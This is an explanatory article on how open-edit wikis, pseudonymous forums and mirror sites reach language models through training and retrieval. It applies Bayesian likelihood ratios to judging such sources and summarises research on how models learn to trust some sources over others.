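# Teaching language models to weigh wikis, forums and anonymous sources as evidence

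## Wikis, forums and mirrors in training and retrieval

Large language models get most of what they state about the world from written text, much of it from websites where people can publish without giving a real name or getting anyone's approval. Wikipedia is the best-known open-edit source, a site whose text almost anyone can change. Reddit is a discussion forum whose users mostly post under invented names. It held more than 27 billion posts and comments by the third quarter of 2026 (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). Mirrors are sites that republish another site's text, sometimes without disclosing that it is copied.

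Wikis, forums and mirrors contain plenty of accurate information, along with mistakes, jokes and some deliberate falsehoods. Human readers judge which is which partly by provenance, meaning where a statement came from and who passed it on. A silly username or a warning at the top of an article changes how much a sensible reader believes. A language model often receives the statement with little of this context.

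### How a statement gets into Wikipedia

Suppose an editor adds a sentence to the article on a small town, giving 1911 as the year its bridge opened. When the editor saves the page, the software stores a new revision, a complete copy of the article, along with the time and the account responsible. On most pages the sentence goes live at once, without review. Anyone who later thinks it is wrong can revert the edit by restoring the earlier text. Automated programs revert some of the obvious vandalism, and volunteers catch more by patrolling the list of recent changes or watching pages they care about.

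Editors who seriously disagree customarily argue it out on the article's talk page, which is public. Some instead revert each other repeatedly, which Wikipedians call an edit war. Administrators can respond by protecting the page. Only accounts that are at least four days old and have made at least ten edits can edit a semi-protected article. A stricter level requires thirty days and 500 edits, and under full protection only administrators can edit. Protection is an ambiguous sign for a reader, because the page has probably attracted trouble but fewer people can now edit it.

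Editors may register under almost any name, or not register at all. Until November 2025, the English Wikipedia labelled an unregistered edit with the IP address of the editor's internet connection, from which readers could sometimes learn a lot. In 2014, for example, a British newspaper linked offensive edits about the Hillsborough stadium disaster to a government network. Wikipedia now shows a temporary account name such as "~2025-01234-78", as Bri, Soni and Oltrepier (2025) reported in *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*, for the newspaper that Wikipedia's editors run. The public can't tell from this name which network an edit came from.

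Wikipedia's editors are mostly unknown, so readers are meant to trust the sources they cite instead. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, everything in an article must be attributable to a reliable published source, and an editor's certainty that something is true is not enough. Quotations, and any material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, need an inline citation that directly supports the wording. Whoever adds the material is responsible for providing the source. If the sentence about the bridge has no reference, another editor may delete it or attach a maintenance tag, which is a warning on a sentence or page. "Citation needed" marks a missing reference, and "failed verification" marks a reference that somebody checked and found did not support the text. Under the policy, editors should immediately remove unsupported contentious claims about living people instead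 of tagging them.

The rule requires only that a reader could check the claim that the bridge opened in 1911. The claim may still be false, because a cited book can be wrong. A sentence can also survive without anyone checking it, since volunteers enforce the rule after publication and only when they happen to look. In May 2005 someone inserted false and defamatory statements into Wikipedia's biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler, and they stayed there until September. Wikipedia does, however, keep an unusually full public record of how its text developed, and a program can read much of it.

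### Forum posts and mirrors

A forum post comes with much less information for judging its reliability. It has a pseudonym, a date and, on Reddit, a score based on other users' upvotes and downvotes. Reddit does not require real names, and only people with an account can comment or vote. Volunteer moderators can remove posts that break the rules of a subreddit (a topical community on Reddit). But posts usually cite no source, and no general rule requires them to. Votes are a poor substitute for sources because people vote for posts they agree with or find funny as well as posts they find useful, so a joke can rank above a correct answer.

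Forums contain a large amount of personal experience, which Wikipedia's rules bar its editors from adding to articles. Klonick and DiResta's *Invisible Source Skew* (2026), an article in the law and security publication Lawfare, describes Reddit as one of the last large, open collections of mostly human conversation, where people fix dishwashers and compare experiences of chemotherapy. Twenty owners of the same dishwasher may be the best available evidence on why it leaks, but they are poor evidence on the correct dose of a drug. Reliability, meaning how often a source's statements of a given kind are true, therefore has to be judged for each source and kind of claim, and a single score for all of reddit.com would hide most of the important differences.

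Mirrors have a different weakness, because they copy a page's text at one moment and usually leave out the revisions, talk page and account names. If Wikipedia's editors revert a falsehood the next day, the copy keeps it until the mirror's owner refreshes the text. In Seigenthaler's case, two reference sites copied the false biography from Wikipedia and kept it up for about three weeks after Wikipedia had corrected its own page. A reader who found the biography on all three sites that summer could have mistaken one anonymous edit for agreement between three publications. Text can also become outdated at the source. Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, appears to have stopped updating in April 2026.

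Wikipedia's policy treats open wikis, forum postings and social media as largely unacceptable sources, with an exception for established experts writing in their own field. Editors also may not cite Wikipedia itself, a mirror of it, or a publication that relies on it as evidence for a fact. Instead, they are expected to find the source that the article cites, confirm that it supports the statement, and use that source directly. A person writing an encyclopedia can work this way, but a language model has generally been trained on the article, the mirror and the forum thread together.

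### The two routes into an answer

Text from wikis, forums and mirrors reaches a chatbot's answer through training or retrieval. Builders have to treat the two separately because each loses different information.

Training adjusts a language model's numerical parameters so that it gets better at predicting the text in an enormous collection of documents. Developers usually reduce web pages to plain text first. A Wikipedia article tends to keep its current wording but lose its revisions and talk page, and often its tags and references. A forum thread may lose its votes. These are all provenance signals, recorded facts about a statement's origin or handling, and the model cannot learn to use a signal that never appears in its training text.

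Training itself also loses information about where claims came from. *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model*, a search consultant's note from August 2026, explains that the finished model holds no searchable copy of the pages. Many documents have changed the same parameters, and nobody can inspect the model to see which comments produced a particular belief, even if the training documents were perfectly labelled.

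Retrieval happens when a user asks a question. The system turns the question into one or more search queries, fetches documents, and places passages from them in the model's input. The model then writes an answer. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets a chatbot report events that happened after its training ended and link to its sources.

In retrieval, the page's address usually survives, which helps, but many designs keep little else. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), built to approximate this setting, labels each document with its web address and leaves the model to judge the rest from the text. A subreddit address does not show whether a post is a plumber's advice or a joke, and a Wikipedia address does not show that the crucial sentence is twenty minutes old or that editors have been fighting over it for a month.

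The two routes also affect each other. In the consultant's recordings of ChatGPT's network traffic, brands that the model wrote into its own first search query appeared in 68.9% of the final answers, while brands that appeared only in the retrieved results made it into 2.1%. These are one practitioner's figures about product recommendations, and they do not establish a cause, since search results may also favour brands famous enough for the model to name. Still, they are consistent with training shaping what the system searches for. If so, cleaning up the retrieved pages will not remove the influence of what the model learned in training.

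### A joke about glue, and a source that vanished

In 2024 Google released AI Overviews, which uses Gemini to summarise a handful of search results at the top of the page. Soon afterwards it recommended that users add glue to their pizza and eat rocks. Ahdritz and Kleiman attribute these answers to facetious Reddit posts and satirical articles from The Onion, which Gemini apparently treated as factual.

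The search component arguably worked in the pizza case, since the post it found was on the right subject, but the system gave that post too much weight. A human reader would have noticed the tone and setting and moved on. Ignoring Reddit altogether would have prevented the error, but it would also have excluded the dishwasher repairs. Google still had AI Overviews switched off for the offending queries in July 2025, more than a year later. That protects people who ask those particular questions, but it doesn't stop the system from treating another joke as serious advice.

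The opposite problem arose in August 2026, when Reddit suddenly lost influence for reasons that outsiders cannot establish. Promptwatch, a firm that tracks which websites AI systems cite, found that Reddit accounted for 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT Search between July 18 and August 7. Between August 14 and 17 the average was 0.52%, a relative fall of 86%. OpenAI gave no public explanation. Klonick and DiResta use the episode as their leading example of "invisible source skew", in which routine product decisions change the sources behind people's answers without the public being able to see or contest the change.

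Outside analysts found a possible cause. On August 8, the share of ChatGPT's background searches restricted to a single named website jumped from 0.37% to 16.8% in one day. A search restricted to a running magazine's site, for example, can't return Reddit pages. But Search Engine Journal points out in *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* that the dates fit badly. Reddit's share slipped from the high 3% range to the mid 2% range on August 8, then fell much further six days later, while the proportion of restricted searches held steady. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked for a change in ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model, and found none. That is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI tries hard to hide those instructions.

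The size of the fall is itself uncertain. Promptwatch called its figure provisional and could not rule out a fault in its own data collection. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported that caveat, along with much smaller declines at Google of 11% in AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode, its conversational search. Individual answers also vary a lot around the average. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT deliberately searched ten years of posts in one subreddit and took six of the answer's eight citations from it.

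The drop does not show that OpenAI had decided forum posts were unreliable. A citation share records how often a system fetched and linked a site, and it would have fallen in much the same way if OpenAI had downgraded Reddit, if a search supplier had returned fewer threads, or if the counting had broken. When Reddit's share fell earlier, from roughly 10% to around 2% in September 2025, one leading theory blamed Google, which had just stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at a time. Other analysts doubted that this could account for the whole decline. Such drops are also not limited to anonymous sources. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reported that by November 2026 ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by as much as 90%, although the publishers' Google rankings were stable.

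A source's influence can also depend on who has access to it. Reddit licenses its content to Google and OpenAI, but in October 2026 it announced a move to a mainly logged-in site, partly to stop unauthorised bots from copying its posts. Developers without a licence may soon have access to fewer Reddit posts, however accurate they are.

Anyone who builds a system on such material adopts these decisions unless they make their own. To make their own, they have to decide how much a statement from a wiki, a forum or a mirror should count, and check how their model already treats each. They then have to supply the histories and warnings the model lacks, train it to use them, and test whether its answers change when the evidence changes.

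## Deciding how much an open or anonymous source should count

Judging whether a model trusts a forum too much or a wiki too little requires knowing how much trust would have been right. According to probability theory, a single report is evidence for a claim to the extent that the source was more likely to make the report if the claim is true than if it is false.

### The likelihood ratio for one report

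Take the sentence giving 1911 as the year the town's bridge opened. Write H for the claim and R for the event that the source asserts it. The likelihood ratio is

P(R if H is true) / P(R if H is false)

and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns it into a change of belief:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a source would assert the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Its report should then multiply a reader's odds by 4. A reader who thought the claim as likely as not should move to a probability of 0.80, and one who gave it a 0.10 chance should move to 0.31. Both give the source the same weight, but they still disagree about the claim. To tell whether a model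 weighs a source properly, one therefore has to look at how much the report changed the model's odds, not just whether the model ends up accepting the claim.

A source's likelihood ratio also differs from its reliability. A desert forecaster who predicts a dry day every morning may be right 95% of the time, but he would have made the same prediction before a storm. His ratio is therefore 1, and his forecasts shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the chance of rain. An accuracy score such as 95% can't be used as a weight without also considering what the source would have written if the facts had been different.

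### When nobody knows how reliable the source is

With an anonymous post, both probabilities in the ratio are unknown. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann offer a simple model for this case. The source is reliable with probability h, and a reliable source asserts the claim if and only if the claim is true. Otherwise the source is unreliable and asserts the claim with probability a, whether or not it is true.

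If the claim is true, the report can come about in two ways. Either the source is reliable, or it is unreliable and happens to assert the claim anyway. These have a combined probability of h + (1−h)a. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source could have made the report, and the probability is (1−h)a. The likelihood ratio is therefore

(h + (1−h)a) / ((1−h)a)

Suppose a reader gives an unknown editor a 40% chance of being reliable (h = 0.4) and thinks an unreliable editor would assert the claim half the time, whether or not it is true (a = 0.5). The likelihood ratio is then 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. This raises a prior of 0.50 to 0.70 and a prior of 0.10 to 0.21. The report deserves some weight, but a claim that started at 0.10 is still probably false.

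The report should also change how reliable the reader thinks the source is. If p is the reader's prior probability for the claim, the new probability that the source is reliable is hp / (hp + (1−h)a). With the same h and a, this probability rises from 0.40 to 0.55 if the reader already thought the claim 90% likely, and falls to 0.12 if the reader thought it 10% likely. This is partly reasonable, since strangers who make wild claims are often wrong, but a model that learned whom to trust only in this way would come to favour sources that share its mistakes. Where possible, estimates of h need to come from claims that somebody has checked independently.

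### Why a specific claim carries more weight

The value of a depends on the claim. An editor who knows nothing about the bridge could easily write that it is old, but would be unlikely to name any particular year. If a falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while h stays at 0.4, the ratio rises from 2.33 to 7.7, which raises an even prior to 0.88 and a prior of 0.10 to 0.46. A specific, hard-to-guess claim is stronger evidence for itself because a source that didn't know the answer would be less likely to make it.

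But specific claims usually start out less probable. If the bridge could have opened in any of fifty years, the prior for 1911 is 0.02, and an editor guessing at random would pick it with the same probability. The claim's specificity raises the likelihood ratio to about 34, yet nearly all of that evidence goes to offsetting the low prior. The reader ends up giving 1911 a probability of 0.41, almost exactly their initial trust in the editor.

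The philosopher Lydia McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, imagines a witness announcing the winner of a fair lottery with 100 tickets. He tells the truth with probability 0.75, and if he speaks falsely he is equally likely to name any of the 99 losing tickets. The chance that he names a given losing ticket is therefore 0.25/99, and the likelihood ratio is 0.75 divided by that, or 297. His announcement raises the probability that the ticket won from 0.01 to 0.75. It doesn't make him less credible, because he had to name some ticket and each was equally improbable.

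McGrew distinguishes claims that are improbable only because they are specific from claims that are improbable by type. A neighbour who reports meeting June walking a collie named Daisy has said something specific but ordinary. If the neighbour reports an elephant named Daisy instead, listeners should think the neighbour less reliable, but they should also think the elephant somewhat more likely than before. An exact date in an unsigned article is usually specific but ordinary, like the collie. A system that marked down every improbable-looking detail would penalise sources for being precise.

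A source's motives also affect how much its word should count. In another of McGrew's lotteries, the announcer's brother owns ticket 1 and has threatened to harm her if she doesn't call it. She would announce his ticket with probability 0.85 if it had won and 0.10 if it had lost. The first probability is only 8.5 times the second, so after she names his ticket, the chance that it won is about 0.08. If she defies him and names ticket 2, that ticket's chance rises from 0.01 to about 0.83. So a detail that would be hard to guess may still be easy to invent if somebody gains from it, as is often true of product praise on a forum.

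McGrew also raises serious objections to Bovens and Hartmann's model. Its reliable witness never errs, so h should be close to zero for almost any real witness, however good their record. Its unreliable witness says things unconnected with the truth, whereas real people with poor eyesight or bad memories still tend to be roughly right. The parameter a has to cover both the number of possible stories and the witness's competence and honesty, and the model has no way to separate them. These objections seem right for a source with a known track record, where a builder should estimate the two probabilities in the ratio directly. They matter less for a stranger, about whom a reader can often say little more than "perhaps they know, perhaps they don't". The model also cannot represent a vandal who writes things because they are false, since no value of h produces a ratio below 1.

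The same framework also applies to several sources. An odd claim from several independent witnesses can deserve more confidence than an ordinary one. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. The reasoning fails if the witnesses copied each other.

### The dispute over trusting Wikipedia

The formulas need values for h and a, and philosophers disagree about whether a reader of Wikipedia can estimate them. Magnus (2009), in *On Trusting Wikipedia*, identifies five ways people check what they read online and argues that Wikipedia frustrates all of them to some degree. Fallis (2008), in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, had already answered an earlier version of this argument, and thinks Wikipedia is fairly reliable and in many respects easier to check than its competitors.

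The most obvious check on a claim is authority, or whether it comes from a source people have reason to trust. Magnus thinks Wikipedia is too varied for this. He says believing something because it appears there is more like trusting "claims made in New York" than claims made in the *New York Times*. His evidence includes a 2005 comparison by the journal *Nature*, whose reviewers found four serious errors in Wikipedia and four in Encyclopædia Britannica. They also found 162 lesser faults in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica. Magnus calculated from the raw data that Wikipedia's articles averaged 3.9 errors, with a standard deviation of 3.5, while Britannica's averaged 3.0, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Wikipedia had more articles with no errors, but it also had the two worst articles.

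Fallis draws a favourable conclusion from the same comparison. He adds that Britannica is the wrong thing to compare Wikipedia with, because people without Wikipedia would mostly use whatever free websites their search engine returned, and those are probably worse. This is a good reason to be glad Wikipedia exists, but it doesn't show how much to believe a given sentence, which is what Magnus wants to know and what a model has to decide.

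Readers also judge a text by whether it sounds competent and whether its claims are plausible. Magnus argues that on Wikipedia, volunteers tidy the prose and delete absurd claims without necessarily checking the rest, so what remains looks fine whether or not it is true. He imagines a plausibility test that accepts every true claim and rejects 95% of false ones. If nine in ten of the original claims are false, about one in three of those that pass will still be false. A reader with the same intuitions learns nothing by applying them again, since every remaining claim has already passed that test.

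Fallis replies that readers lose little when spelling and grammar are corrected, because research has found no correlation between such mistakes and inaccuracy. He accepts that removing absurd claims deprives some readers of a useful warning, but points out that others would have believed them. Both points seem fair, but neither helps a reader judge the plausible claims that remain. Judging those claims is even harder for a language model that judges retrieved pages mainly by how they read.

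Another method, which Magnus calls calibration, is to check the claims one knows about and extrapolate to the others. Someone who knows a little about black holes can check the basic facts in Wikipedia's article, but thousands of earlier readers could too, and they will have corrected any mistakes there. The claims beyond common knowledge "could be written by crackpots". The last method, comparing several websites, fails when the sites have copied from Wikipedia. Fallis thinks people can easily recognise a word-for-word copy, but Magnus answers that an old copy or a paraphrase is much less obvious.

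Fallis argues more broadly that reliability is only one thing to want from a source. He also counts how much people can learn from it, how quickly, and how many of them can do so, and he thinks Wikipedia does well on all three. Even a fairly unreliable source is useful to readers who trust it the right amount, because they can raise their confidence in a claim without accepting it outright. Likelihood ratios can represent this, since a ratio of 1.5 is a reason to raise confidence slightly, and a system that discards every such source loses that information.

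Scientists stake their reputations on what they publish. In *The Epistemic Cultures of Science and Wikipedia*, the philosopher K. Brad Wray (2009) argues that Wikipedia's contributors do not, and that they "stand to lose nothing" when others find their contributions misleading or false.

An invented name can still carry a reputation. In 2004 the researcher Alex Halavais used one pseudonymous account to insert 13 false claims into Wikipedia articles, and volunteers removed them all within three hours. According to Magnus, somebody noticed that the account had made bad changes and undid them all. People with no reputation at stake may also contribute well. Fallis cites evidence that anonymous editors who have made only a few changes tend to make changes that last, as do registered editors who have made many. But a change can last without being true. Magnus notes that an urban myth can persist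 for years while people who believe it polish the wording.

Anonymity also has benefits. Fallis observes that people may keep quiet about a powerful organisation if it can identify them. Wray's argument is still a good reason not to rely much on an unknown editor's word, but whether it is a good reason to distrust Wikipedia depends on what happens to edits after they are saved.

### Author, process and cited reference

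A reader might trust a sentence on Wikipedia because of its author, the process that produced it or the reference it cites. Each of these reasons requires different evidence, and people often confuse them.

To trust an author, readers need some idea of what that person knows and wants. Fallis thinks finding this out is mostly impractical, and no easier with traditional encyclopedias, which rarely list the author of each entry. Magnus agrees that the author's identity matters little, since people believe newspaper stories without knowing anything about the reporter. Both therefore focus on how the source is produced. Fallis, drawing on the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen's work on group testimony, argues that people can trust what a group produces if they know that its process is reliable. Magnus doubts that Wikipedia has a single process. When he asked people to assess articles on philosophical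 topics, one praised the entry on phenomenology as a model of its kind, while a reviewer called part of the entry on bioethics "pure axe-grinding".

Correction also takes time. Magnus measured this by planting 28 small falsehoods in Wikipedia's biographies of philosophers. Within 48 hours, other editors had corrected or flagged 10 of them, or 36%, and he then removed the rest himself. If true sentences always survive for two days and false ones survive 64% of the time, a true sentence is only about 1.6 times as likely to survive that long as a false one (a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.64). This figure comes from a small experiment done before 2009 on one kind of article, so it isn't a reliable constant for Wikipedia today. But it is the right kind of measurement, and a builder could repeat it for other subjects and longer periods without planting anything, by tracking errors that editors later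 found.

A reader who opens the book cited in a Wikipedia article and finds the claim there no longer depends on Wikipedia. A reference that nobody has opened is worth less because, as Magnus points out, a contributor can invent a source or misunderstand a real one. If the book is right 95% of the time, the article reports such books correctly 90% of the time, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, the chance that the book is right and the article reports it correctly is about 86%. A builder should treat "has a reference" and "somebody checked the reference" as separate facts.

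### Three cases

The table applies Bovens and Hartmann's formula to a well-watched article, an obscure biography and a forum post. The values of h and a are illustrative guesses. The last two columns show the resulting probability for readers who started at 0.50 and 0.10.

| Statement | h | a | Ratio | From 0.50 | From 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referenced sentence, two years old, in a well-watched article | 0.9 | 0.3 | 31 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
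| Sentence added to the same article twenty minutes ago | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Unreferenced accusation in an obscure biography | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Forum post: "my dishwasher's door seal leaked after two years" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 24 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Same post: "they all leak because the maker changed the seal" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.65 | 0.17 |

An older sentence in the well-watched article has a high ratio because many people who could have corrected it have seen it. Those people haven't yet seen a new sentence in the same article, so the reader has to trust an unknown editor.

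An obscure biography has few readers to correct it, and sometimes one or two of them have a strong interest in what it says. Fallis mentions members of Congress changing their own entries. People also use biographies to settle scores, which is why *a* is high for an accusation. If a grave accusation has a prior of one in ten thousand, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises it only to about 1.5 in ten thousand, so a model shouldn't repeat it. Fallis finds some reassurance in the fact that errors on neglected pages mislead few people, but this no longer holds when a chatbot repeats them to users who would never have opened the page.

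The forum post is a first-hand report, so it may be better evidence of what happened than an encyclopedia, whose entries are almost never the original source of what they contain. Magnus gives a similar example, in which Alice reads about a concert on a fan site run by Bob, who claims to have been there. She is justified in believing him if she has good reason to think that he attended and is being honest. Offline she could ask to see his ticket stub or talk to a mutual friend, but online she may have only his word, unless other members of a community she knows will vouch for him. The dishwasher owner is in Bob's position. Most people who describe a leaking seal in detail probably had one, but the owner has no special knowledge of why the seal failed or how often other machines leak, and people whose machines work have little reason to post. The owner's account of the leak should therefore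 count for more than any claim in the same post about its cause or about other machines.

What a system should do with a claim depends on how serious a mistake would be, as well as on these ratios. Fallis points out that people need much more assurance when choosing a medical treatment than when satisfying their curiosity. A probability of 0.78 might be enough for the date of a bridge, particularly if the system gives the source, but it would be far too low for the dose of a drug.

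### Who decides what counts as reliable

Someone has to choose how much weight each source gets, or train a model to choose. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which Anthropic uses to shape the character and behaviour of its Claude models, says that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and describes honesty as partly a matter of continually tracking the truth. It also lists how to weight "search results with differing levels of reliability" among the topics on which Anthropic might issue more specific guidelines, but that entry doesn't give any weights.

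Askell and colleagues mostly prefer good judgment to fixed rules, because rules often fail to anticipate the situation. The dishwasher post, only half of which is useful, supports this preference. But they also see a case for firm rules where errors would do serious harm, or where flexibility would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Both conditions can hold on the open web, where a company may profit from posting fake reviews. A sensible system might therefore judge most posts on their merits but never rely on one for a drug dose.

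Wikipedia's volunteers argue in public about which publications are reliable enough to cite, which makes their judgments attractive to anyone who needs ready-made ratings. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, is a prominent critic of the volunteers' authority over quality. The Signpost (2009), the newspaper run by Wikipedia's editors, reported his argument that an article can be only as good as "the most persistent and aggressive people who follow" it will allow. He favoured the model of Citizendium, a rival encyclopedia he had founded, in which experts have the final say in their own fields.

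Sanger was writing about articles, but his objection also applies to ratings of sources. If stubborn people can win an argument over a paragraph by outlasting everyone else, they can also win one over a newspaper's rating. Fallis, who is much friendlier to Wikipedia, accepts that its experts rarely get deference and that many are understandably unwilling to fight for their edits. But there are too few experts to check everything quickly, and Fallis values Wikipedia partly because new material doesn't have to wait for an editor's approval.

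Ratings from volunteers, an expert panel or a developer are all reports from sources of uncertain reliability. A builder doesn't have to choose among them on principle, but can compare each set, subject by subject, with claims whose truth has been established independently. Magnus's warning about calibration also applies here. The test claims have to include obscure ones, because ratings that look accurate on well-known facts may be worthless on the rest.

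## How training teaches a model which sources to believe

A language model usually learns in training to favour some sources over others, before its developers try to teach it how to weigh them. In pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, a statement that agrees with other documents is more useful for predicting them than one that conflicts with them. If the useful statements tend to come with a recognisable feature, such as a web address or good spelling, the model can end up learning more from documents that have that feature. Developers later train the model to prefer some answers to others, which can also teach it to favour some sources by name.

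Training can teach a model which sources to believe without anyone intending it to. It responds to signals such as agreement, repetition and predictability, without checking whether statements are true. On the web, these signals often accompany truth, but not always.

### An experiment with two invented sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that has found a source reliable learns more from that source's next statement. They used sources that meant nothing to the model beforehand. Their work first appeared in 2023, and much of the later discussion starts from it.

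The researchers used Pythia, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a set of facts about 4,000 famous people. Six questions about each person covered gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. The researchers replaced the names with aliases, random strings such as "xyz". They then wrote definitions linking aliases to names and put a tag in front of each one, another random string that stood for the source. A definition might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag.

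The first stage trained Pythia further on definitions and question-and-answer pairs, each as a separate document. One tag always marked definitions that agreed with the answers, and another always marked definitions that disagreed. For example, a definition with the first tag might link xyz to Cleopatra, and a question about what xyz did would have the answer "queen". A definition with the second tag might link abc to Socrates, while the answers described somebody who had lived in the UK. The first tag therefore behaved like a reliable source and the second like an unreliable one, but the model could learn this only by combining information from different documents.

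The second stage used new aliases and new people, with definitions but no questions. This time the definitions under both tags were correct. When the researchers asked about the new people, the model answered more accurately about those whose definitions carried the reliable tag. It had internalised those definitions more, meaning it treated them as true when answering related questions. For example, a model that had internalised the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell a tourist who wanted to see the tower to go to Rome.

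The second stage contained no answers to predict, so favouring the reliable tag gave the model no advantage there. The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, so it had apparently not just memorised one kind better. The first stage had changed how much it learned from each kind of document. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because the model learned something about how to learn without any step designed to teach it. They repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds, each with new tags, aliases and division of the people into groups. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias.

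### What strengthened and weakened the effect

Few real sources are always right or always wrong, so the researchers also varied how well the tags predicted agreement. When each tag marked agreeing definitions half the time, the model ignored the tags. As the tags became more informative, the model increasingly favoured definitions with the reliable tag. When the tags were accurate 95% of the time, it internalised wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than right definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the right ones. If models trained on real web text behave the same way, a rare hoax in a good encyclopedia could influence them more than a correct post on a bad forum.

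The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at one billion parameters. That makes sense, since a model can't detect the conflict until it has learned that Socrates didn't live in the UK. The researchers also found the effect in GPT-Neo, Llama 2 and T5, and a weak version in a tiny model that they trained from scratch on number puzzles.

The effect was dependable only when the person's name came at the end of the definition. When the name came before the alias, the model generally failed to learn the link in the direction that the questions required. This resembles the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". A model may therefore fail to benefit from a reliable source because of the source's wording.

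In the second stage, the researchers included a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable one. This is still unexplained, since a model that had learned to trust the reliable tag should have done the opposite. The order of training may be part of the reason, because the model did better with the reliable tag when the researchers mixed the two stages into one. The experiment therefore shows that the model favors sources with a good record over those with a bad one, but it doesn't show that the model favors them over sources with no record. This gap matters a lot for anonymous sources, many of which have no record.

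### Two possible mechanisms

A document's gradient shows how to adjust the model's parameters to predict that document better. If the gradients for a definition and for the answers about its alias point in similar directions, training on the definition will also improve the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage of training aligns these gradients more for definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable one.

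They checked this by computing cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. During the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, the definitions with the reliable tag already had gradients closer to those of their questions and answers than the others did. The cause of this alignment is less clear. Training on small batches of documents is known to favour parameter settings at which different batches have similar gradients, and this tendency weakens as batches grow. The effect also weakened with larger batches, and it practically disappeared when the model processed all the data at once. But accuracy fell on everything else too, so the test was inconclusive.

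The other possible explanation is that the model stores definitions with different tags in slightly different ways, then learns to retrieve only the useful ones when it answers. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify which tag an alias had carried from the model's internal activity during a question. The classifier failed for definitions in the standard order, so the model was probably not using the tag when it answered. A source can apparently affect what a model learns without leaving a record that is easy to read afterwards.

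The researchers find it helpful to think of the model as having learned that one tag meant "true" and the other "false", but they doubt that this explanation would have predicted the result. When they used "is" and "is not" as tags, without the first stage, the model separated the two when asked for names but not when asked about attributes such as nationality. This was an early sign that explicit denials may not work as intended.

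*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the same result as inference to a hidden cause: the model infers a source's reliability from answers scattered through its training data. It also cites Berglund and colleagues (2023) for a parallel finding. This description is reasonable but adds no test on realistic text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used what they call toy datasets, and they leave reproducing the effect on real models' training data to future work.

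### Formal writing and agreement with the majority

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran the nearest independent test in *Formality is Favored*. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies of each, in different styles. They then trained the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several wordings of both biographies and checked which version of each fact the model rated as more probable. A model with no preference would favor each style half the time.

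The model favoured the newspaper version over the social media version for 60.7% of facts, and over a version written like a novel for 63.9%. It favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 59.5% of cases. The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the test sentences were themselves written like a novel, so the model wasn't just matching styles. Three other models showed the same preferences, with one version of Pythia favouring newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time. A model could therefore favour a press release over a forum post partly because the post is misspelled, however much its author knows about the subject.

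Li and colleagues suspected that models learn these preferences from which kinds of text agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they invented newspapers and began biographies with "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some people, they added further biographies without a named source. For others, the training data contained only conflicting biographies from two newspapers. When the extra biographies supported both newspapers equally, the model showed almost no preference. When most of them supported one newspaper, the model also favoured that newspaper on the people who had no extra biographies.

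This is much like the result with random tags, except that the model learned to trust the newspapers because they agreed with most of the other text. That other text doesn't have to be correct or come from independent sources. If dozens of mirrors repeated one newspaper's mistakes, the same kind of learning might make a model trust that newspaper more, although Li and colleagues did not test copied text. Little of what models learn about reliability in this way seems to affect their behaviour in conversation. In finished models, *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changes of belief followed a source's popularity slightly more than its reliability, though both only weakly.

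### Training with the web address attached

Ordinary pretraining discards each page's address, which removes the most obvious clue to its source. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that restoring such a clue could make a large difference. They trained small models on invented biographies. One eighth of the text was about people whose details appeared 100 times during training. The rest was junk, drawn from biographies of 100 million other people, so the same person rarely appeared twice. Adding the junk reduced the useful knowledge the models stored by a factor of up to 20.

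The researchers then put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, without telling the models what it meant. With the token, the models stored about half as much as they would have without the junk, and with 300 exposures instead of 100, they stored just as much. Allen-Zhu and Li propose adding domain names such as wikipedia.org to training documents so that models can learn on their own which sites contain a lot of knowledge.

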